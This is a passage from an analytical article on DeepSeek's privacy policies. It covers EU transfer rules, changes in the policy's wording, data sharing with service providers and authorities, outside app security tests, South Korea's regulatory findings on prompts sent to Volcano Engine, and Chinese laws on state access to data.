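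There is still a practical case for Berlin's approach. A company that collects data through a Dublin office and sends them to Hangzhou must comply with Chapter V, but one that collects the same data directly from Hangzhou, with no European office, avoids it. The data end up in the same place either way, and Chinese authorities can make the same demands. According to Shoosmiths, US law had a similar gap. A Justice Department rule restricted bulk data transfers to China, including combined IP and email addresses of more than 100,000 people, but it was not aimed at individuals who chose to hand over their own data.

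The two readings require a regulator to prove different things. On Berlin's reading, DeepSeek's ordinary service is unlawful as long as the data go to China without adequate safeguards. On Christakis's, storage in China is not unlawful by itself, so a regulator must prove a specific failing, such as poor security or a missing legal ground.

### The storage wording after January 2025

DeepSeek has listed China as the storage location in every known version of the policy, but it has changed its description of how data get there.

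| Version | Wording for all users | Wording for European users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | "secure servers" in China | No separate terms |
| 14 February 2025 | "secure servers" in China | Data may reach China by "direct provision" or by "a transfer" |
| 22 December 2025 | "directly collect, process and store" in China | Same as February 2025 |
| 10 February 2026 | "directly collect, process and store" in China | Same as the wording for all users |

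In February 2025, DeepSeek wrote that storing Europeans' data in China might involve "a direct provision of your personal data to us" or a transfer by DeepSeek or a third party, which left both legal readings open. Christakis takes "direct provision" to mean ordinary use of the chatbot, and suggests that "transfer" may refer to cases involving other companies.

By February 2026, DeepSeek had replaced the sentence about transfers in its European terms with a statement that it directly collects, processes and stores data in China. It kept the general promise to use "appropriate safeguards" where required. DeepSeek gave no reason for the change. The new statement matches the argument that Chapter V does not apply to ordinary use, but whether Chapter V applies depends on how the data move, not on the policy's wording. If DeepSeek sends a European's prompt to another company in China, that is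 a transfer even if the policy does not mention it.

In February 2025, DeepSeek told Europeans that it "may" process and store their data in China. A year later, it stated more clearly that it does. It also dropped the word "secure" from the storage clause but kept its general promise of commercially reasonable security. According to Christakis, as of January 2026 DeepSeek had not offered European users the option of storing their data elsewhere.

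## Who could receive the data: service providers, group companies and authorities

Under the December 2024 policy, DeepSeek could pass users' data to service providers, advertising and analytics partners, other companies in its group, the parties to a merger or sale, and public authorities. The policy listed these recipients by type without naming the companies, which Article 13 of the GDPR allows. But in January 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller must normally tell people who ask who has actually received their data. Marta could therefore have asked which companies had her tenancy agreement, although she would have had to email DeepSeek in China.

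### Commercial recipients

The February 2025 version of the policy has the fullest surviving text of the sharing clauses. In it, DeepSeek says it shares every category of data it collects with service providers that help it run and develop the chatbot. It says providers get only the data they need for their work and may use it only on DeepSeek's instructions. But DeepSeek decides what a provider needs, so the clause does not prevent it from sending whole prompts.

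The December policy also allowed DeepSeek to share information from people's use of the service with advertising or analytics partners, according to Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek’s privacy policies*. The wording Digiday quotes is broad enough to include prompts. It mentions only sharing, although Tom's Hardware took it to mean that DeepSeek might sell data. Digiday found different rules at DeepSeek's competitors. Google said it did not use Gemini conversations to target advertising, and OpenAI said it avoided sharing users' content for marketing. Perplexity, an AI search company, said it might disclose user data to companies that advertise on its platforms.

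South Korea's intelligence agency went further in February 2025, saying that DeepSeek gave advertisers unlimited access to user data. The agency published no evidence of this and may have been describing the lack of limits in the policy. The sharing section of DeepSeek's policy, as revised on 14 February, has no separate heading for advertising partners. DeepSeek may have moved them into the list of example service providers, which is missing from the stored copy.

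The clause on DeepSeek's corporate group has changed more visibly:

| Version | Data the group could process | Purposes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Not recorded in the surviving quotations | Storage, content delivery, security, research and development, analytics, support and content moderation |
| February 2025 | Data from users and data collected automatically | The same, without content moderation |
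| February 2026 | The same, plus data from other sources | The February 2025 list, plus "foundation model training and optimization" |

Content moderation means checking prompts and answers for prohibited material. Its removal from the list does not show that group companies stopped doing it, since DeepSeek could also describe such checks as security. The 2026 text's addition of model training is more informative. "Research and development" could already have included training, but users now know that group companies other than the controller may train models on their data, though not which ones. DeepSeek has never stated in these clauses whether the group includes the Beijing company that it removed as a controller, or High-Flyer, the hedge fund linked to DeepSeek's founder.

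The clause on corporate transactions covers mergers, sales of assets or shares, reorganisations, financing and changes of control. A prospective investor could therefore receive user data before any sale. In the February 2025 text, DeepSeek does not limit the kinds of data involved or promise to tell users first. Carey Lening, a privacy consultant who read the December version for Digiday, also found no details about these transactions.

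Users can start some of the sharing themselves. If they sign in through a social network, DeepSeek shares data with that network. By 2026 users could also create a web link to a conversation, and DeepSeek warned that automated programs could copy the conversation if someone published the link.

### What outside tests found

Privado, which sells privacy-testing software, tested the version of DeepSeek's Android app available on 27 January 2025 in California. *DeepSeek App* (Antil, 2025) reports that the app sent device details and identifiers to Google, to ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and to ishumei, a Chinese company whose service profiles devices. The report's detailed results show prompts going only to DeepSeek, although its introduction implies that Google and ByteDance also received them. The test found no advertising data. It also found no keystroke data, which somewhat supports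 DeepSeek's later denial that it collected typing patterns.

A test of this kind records only the first server that receives data from the phone, so it cannot detect whether DeepSeek's server then forwards a prompt to another company. According to BGR, Wired also found DeepSeek sending data to Volcengine and to the Chinese search company Baidu.

NowSecure analysed the iPhone app and found that DeepSeek had turned off App Transport Security, an Apple feature that makes apps use encrypted connections, KrebsOnSecurity reported. The app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so the operator of a café's wifi network, for example, could have read it. For other data, the app used Triple DES, an outdated encryption method, with a key written into the app. Anyone who extracted the key from one copy could use it to decrypt data from another. NowSecure also saw data going to Volcengine,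 ByteDance's cloud platform. It did not show that prompts were sent unencrypted or that ByteDance used the data for its own purposes.

Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, found code on DeepSeek's login page linked to China Mobile, a company barred from operating in the United States, and independent researchers confirmed this. The code seems to be part of account creation and login, according to AP's *Researchers say China's DeepSeek chatbot is linked to state telecom*. Neither Feroot nor the other researchers saw data reach China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. The code may have been there because Chinese mobile operators offer services that confirm a customer's phone number at login.

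### The prompts sent to Volcano Engine

South Korea's PIPC was able to learn more than these tests could show because DeepSeek gave it documents on its transfers abroad. On 24 April 2025 the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate that operates Volcengine, received the text of prompts as well as device, network and app information.

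Radio Free Asia reported that the commission estimated the transfers might have affected about 1.5 million users, based on roughly 50,000 daily users over a month. The commission appears to have multiplied 50,000 by 30 days, which would count a daily user 30 times, so the number of different people was probably much smaller.

DeepSeek told the PIPC that it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience. According to the commission's statement, DeepSeek said Volcano "operates as a separate legal entity unrelated to ByteDance operations" and promised that nobody would use the data for marketing. The commission accepted that DeepSeek might need a cloud provider but saw no need to send it entire prompts. Separate legal status is weak reassurance, because a legally separate affiliate can still share owners, staff or systems with its parent.

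From 10 April, DeepSeek blocked further transfers of prompts. *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent* (Lee and Yim, 2025) attributes this date to the commission's statement, and two other reports give the same date. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March instead.

The PIPC found that DeepSeek had not obtained consent for the transfers or disclosed them in its policy. Korean law requires companies to give details such as the recipient's name and country, so a general reference to service providers was not enough. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get their permission.

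The commission issued a corrective recommendation that DeepSeek delete the prompts held by Volcano, though some headlines called it an order. Korea JoongAng Daily explains that such a recommendation is binding only if the company accepts it within ten days. It then has the force of a correction order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days.

On 28 April, DeepSeek published a Korean policy that disclosed the four foreign recipients and told users they could refuse the transfers. A commission official said at the time that the commission had not yet verified that Volcano had deleted the prompts, according to The Asia Business Daily. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but that alone does not confirm the deletion.

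DeepSeek's cookies policies name a few providers. The version of 21 March 2025 listed ishumei and Cloudflare for security and Intercom for customer support (DeepSeek, 2025). Cloudflare and Intercom are US companies. Ishumei's cookies could last 400 days. By July 2026, the British version listed ishumei and Amazon's cloud business AWS, but no longer Cloudflare or Intercom. Neither document names ByteDance, although Bekos and colleagues saw DeepSeek's site send chat titles to a ByteDance tracker in May 2026. A cookies policy lists companies that place files in the browser, but a company can receive data without placing any.

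### The authorities clause

In the February 2025 version, DeepSeek reserved the right to "access, preserve, and share" any data it collects with law enforcement agencies, public authorities, copyright holders or other third parties. It could do so if it had a "good faith belief" that this was necessary for certain purposes. One purpose in the December version was to "comply with applicable law, legal process, or government requests", as quoted in Creative Collaboration's *DeepSeek AI collects keystroke data and more, storing it in Chinese servers* (2025).

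The good-faith test depends on what DeepSeek honestly believes. If the police send a defective order and DeepSeek sincerely thinks it must obey, handing over the data is consistent with the policy. The policy also lists "government requests" separately from "legal process", so the phrase can include a request without a court order. The surviving wording does not commit DeepSeek to challenging requests or telling the user about them.

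DeepSeek's more detailed terms for European users allowed it to disclose data to protect someone's life or health in an emergency, or to comply with a "valid legal request" such as a court order. DeepSeek also claimed a legitimate interest in sharing information with "regulators or other government entities", a much broader basis for disclosure. Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies processing only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. A Chinese order therefore does not qualify, so DeepSeek would need another ground, probably legitimate interest, which it would have to weigh against the user's rights.

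DeepSeek's clause on disclosing data to authorities was fairly ordinary for a chatbot company. OpenAI's privacy policy of November 2024 also allowed disclosure to authorities and other third parties if OpenAI believed in good faith that the law required it, or if it decided, in its sole discretion, that a user had broken its terms. DeepSeek's wording was looser in one respect, since it covered government requests, which are not always legally binding. The larger difference is in the laws that apply to the two companies. US authorities, like Chinese ones, can demand data and impose secrecy, but in the US a company can contest the demand before an independent court.

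### Chinese law on state access

Four Chinese laws are central to the question of state access, and all of them were in force when DeepSeek released R1.

| Law | Main provisions | Limits and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017, amended 2018) | Organisations and citizens must support and cooperate with intelligence work (Article 7). Intelligence bodies may ask them for help (Article 14) | Cooperation must be in accordance with law, and intelligence work must respect human rights (Article 8) |
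| Data Security Law (2021) | Organisations must cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations (Article 35) | The authorities must follow strict approval procedures. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (Article 48) |
| Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended from January 2026) | Network operators must give police and state security bodies technical support (Article 28 before the amendment) | The duty covers national security and criminal investigations |
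| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | State bodies may process personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require (Article 34) | They need not notify the person if the law requires secrecy or notice would impede their work (Articles 18 and 35) |

The amended Cybersecurity Law keeps the duty to assist under a new article number. None of these provisions exempts foreigners' data. If the police in Hangzhou wanted Marta's conversations for an investigation, they could approach DeepSeek without asking the Portuguese authorities for help.

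Many critics conclude that a Chinese company cannot refuse a government demand for data. The German law professor Philipp Hacker wrote, in a post quoted by Digiday, that Chinese companies must hand over their data whenever the government wants it. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, made a related argument about the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019. Lawyers supporting Huawei had argued that Chinese statutes did not oblige it to help with spying. Clarke was unconvinced, arguing that legal limits mean little if a company cannot realistically enforce them against the state.

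Other scholars, including Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, caution against reading Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law as an unlimited duty to hand over data. The article is among the law's general provisions and does not describe a procedure for obtaining a company's records. It also requires cooperation to be "in accordance with law", which suggests that the authorities need a specific power granted elsewhere. Daum does not conclude that the data are safe, since the Chinese state has other ways of putting pressure on companies.

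The narrower reading is persuasive for Article 7, but it helps DeepSeek's users less than it first appears to. Article 35 of the Data Security Law gives authorities a specific power to obtain data, with a penalty for refusing. They need approval to use it, but not from an independent court. The Personal Information Protection Law formally restricts state bodies, but a person who never learns of a request can hardly complain that it was excessive. DeepSeek also needs Chinese regulators' permission to operate in China, so it has a strong reason to comply even with requests it could lawfully resist.

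### Evidence of actual access

These laws define what Chinese authorities can demand, but they don't show whether the authorities have obtained DeepSeek users' data. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) cited the unlawful transfer of data to China, not a known case of state access, when it reported the app to Apple and Google. Christakis and Raj likewise attribute bans on using the app on government devices, in countries including Australia, Japan and Canada, to concern about potential access by Chinese intelligence services. The PIPC's findings concern a private cloud company.

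Some US officials have made stronger claims. In April 2025, the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek channelled Americans' data to the party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. Published tests of the login page do not support this, because the researchers saw no data reach China Mobile. In June, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official spoke anonymously and provided no evidence that outsiders could check.

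Lee and Yim reported that China's Foreign Ministry responded to the Korean findings by saying the government had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. The statement does not rule out lawful requests, which the Data Security Law provides for.

No public evidence confirms that Chinese authorities have obtained a DeepSeek user's conversations. This is weak reassurance, because the National Intelligence Law requires people who know about intelligence work to keep it secret. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek does not appear to publish regular counts of government requests for user data. Even if it did, the counts might leave out requests it had to keep secret.
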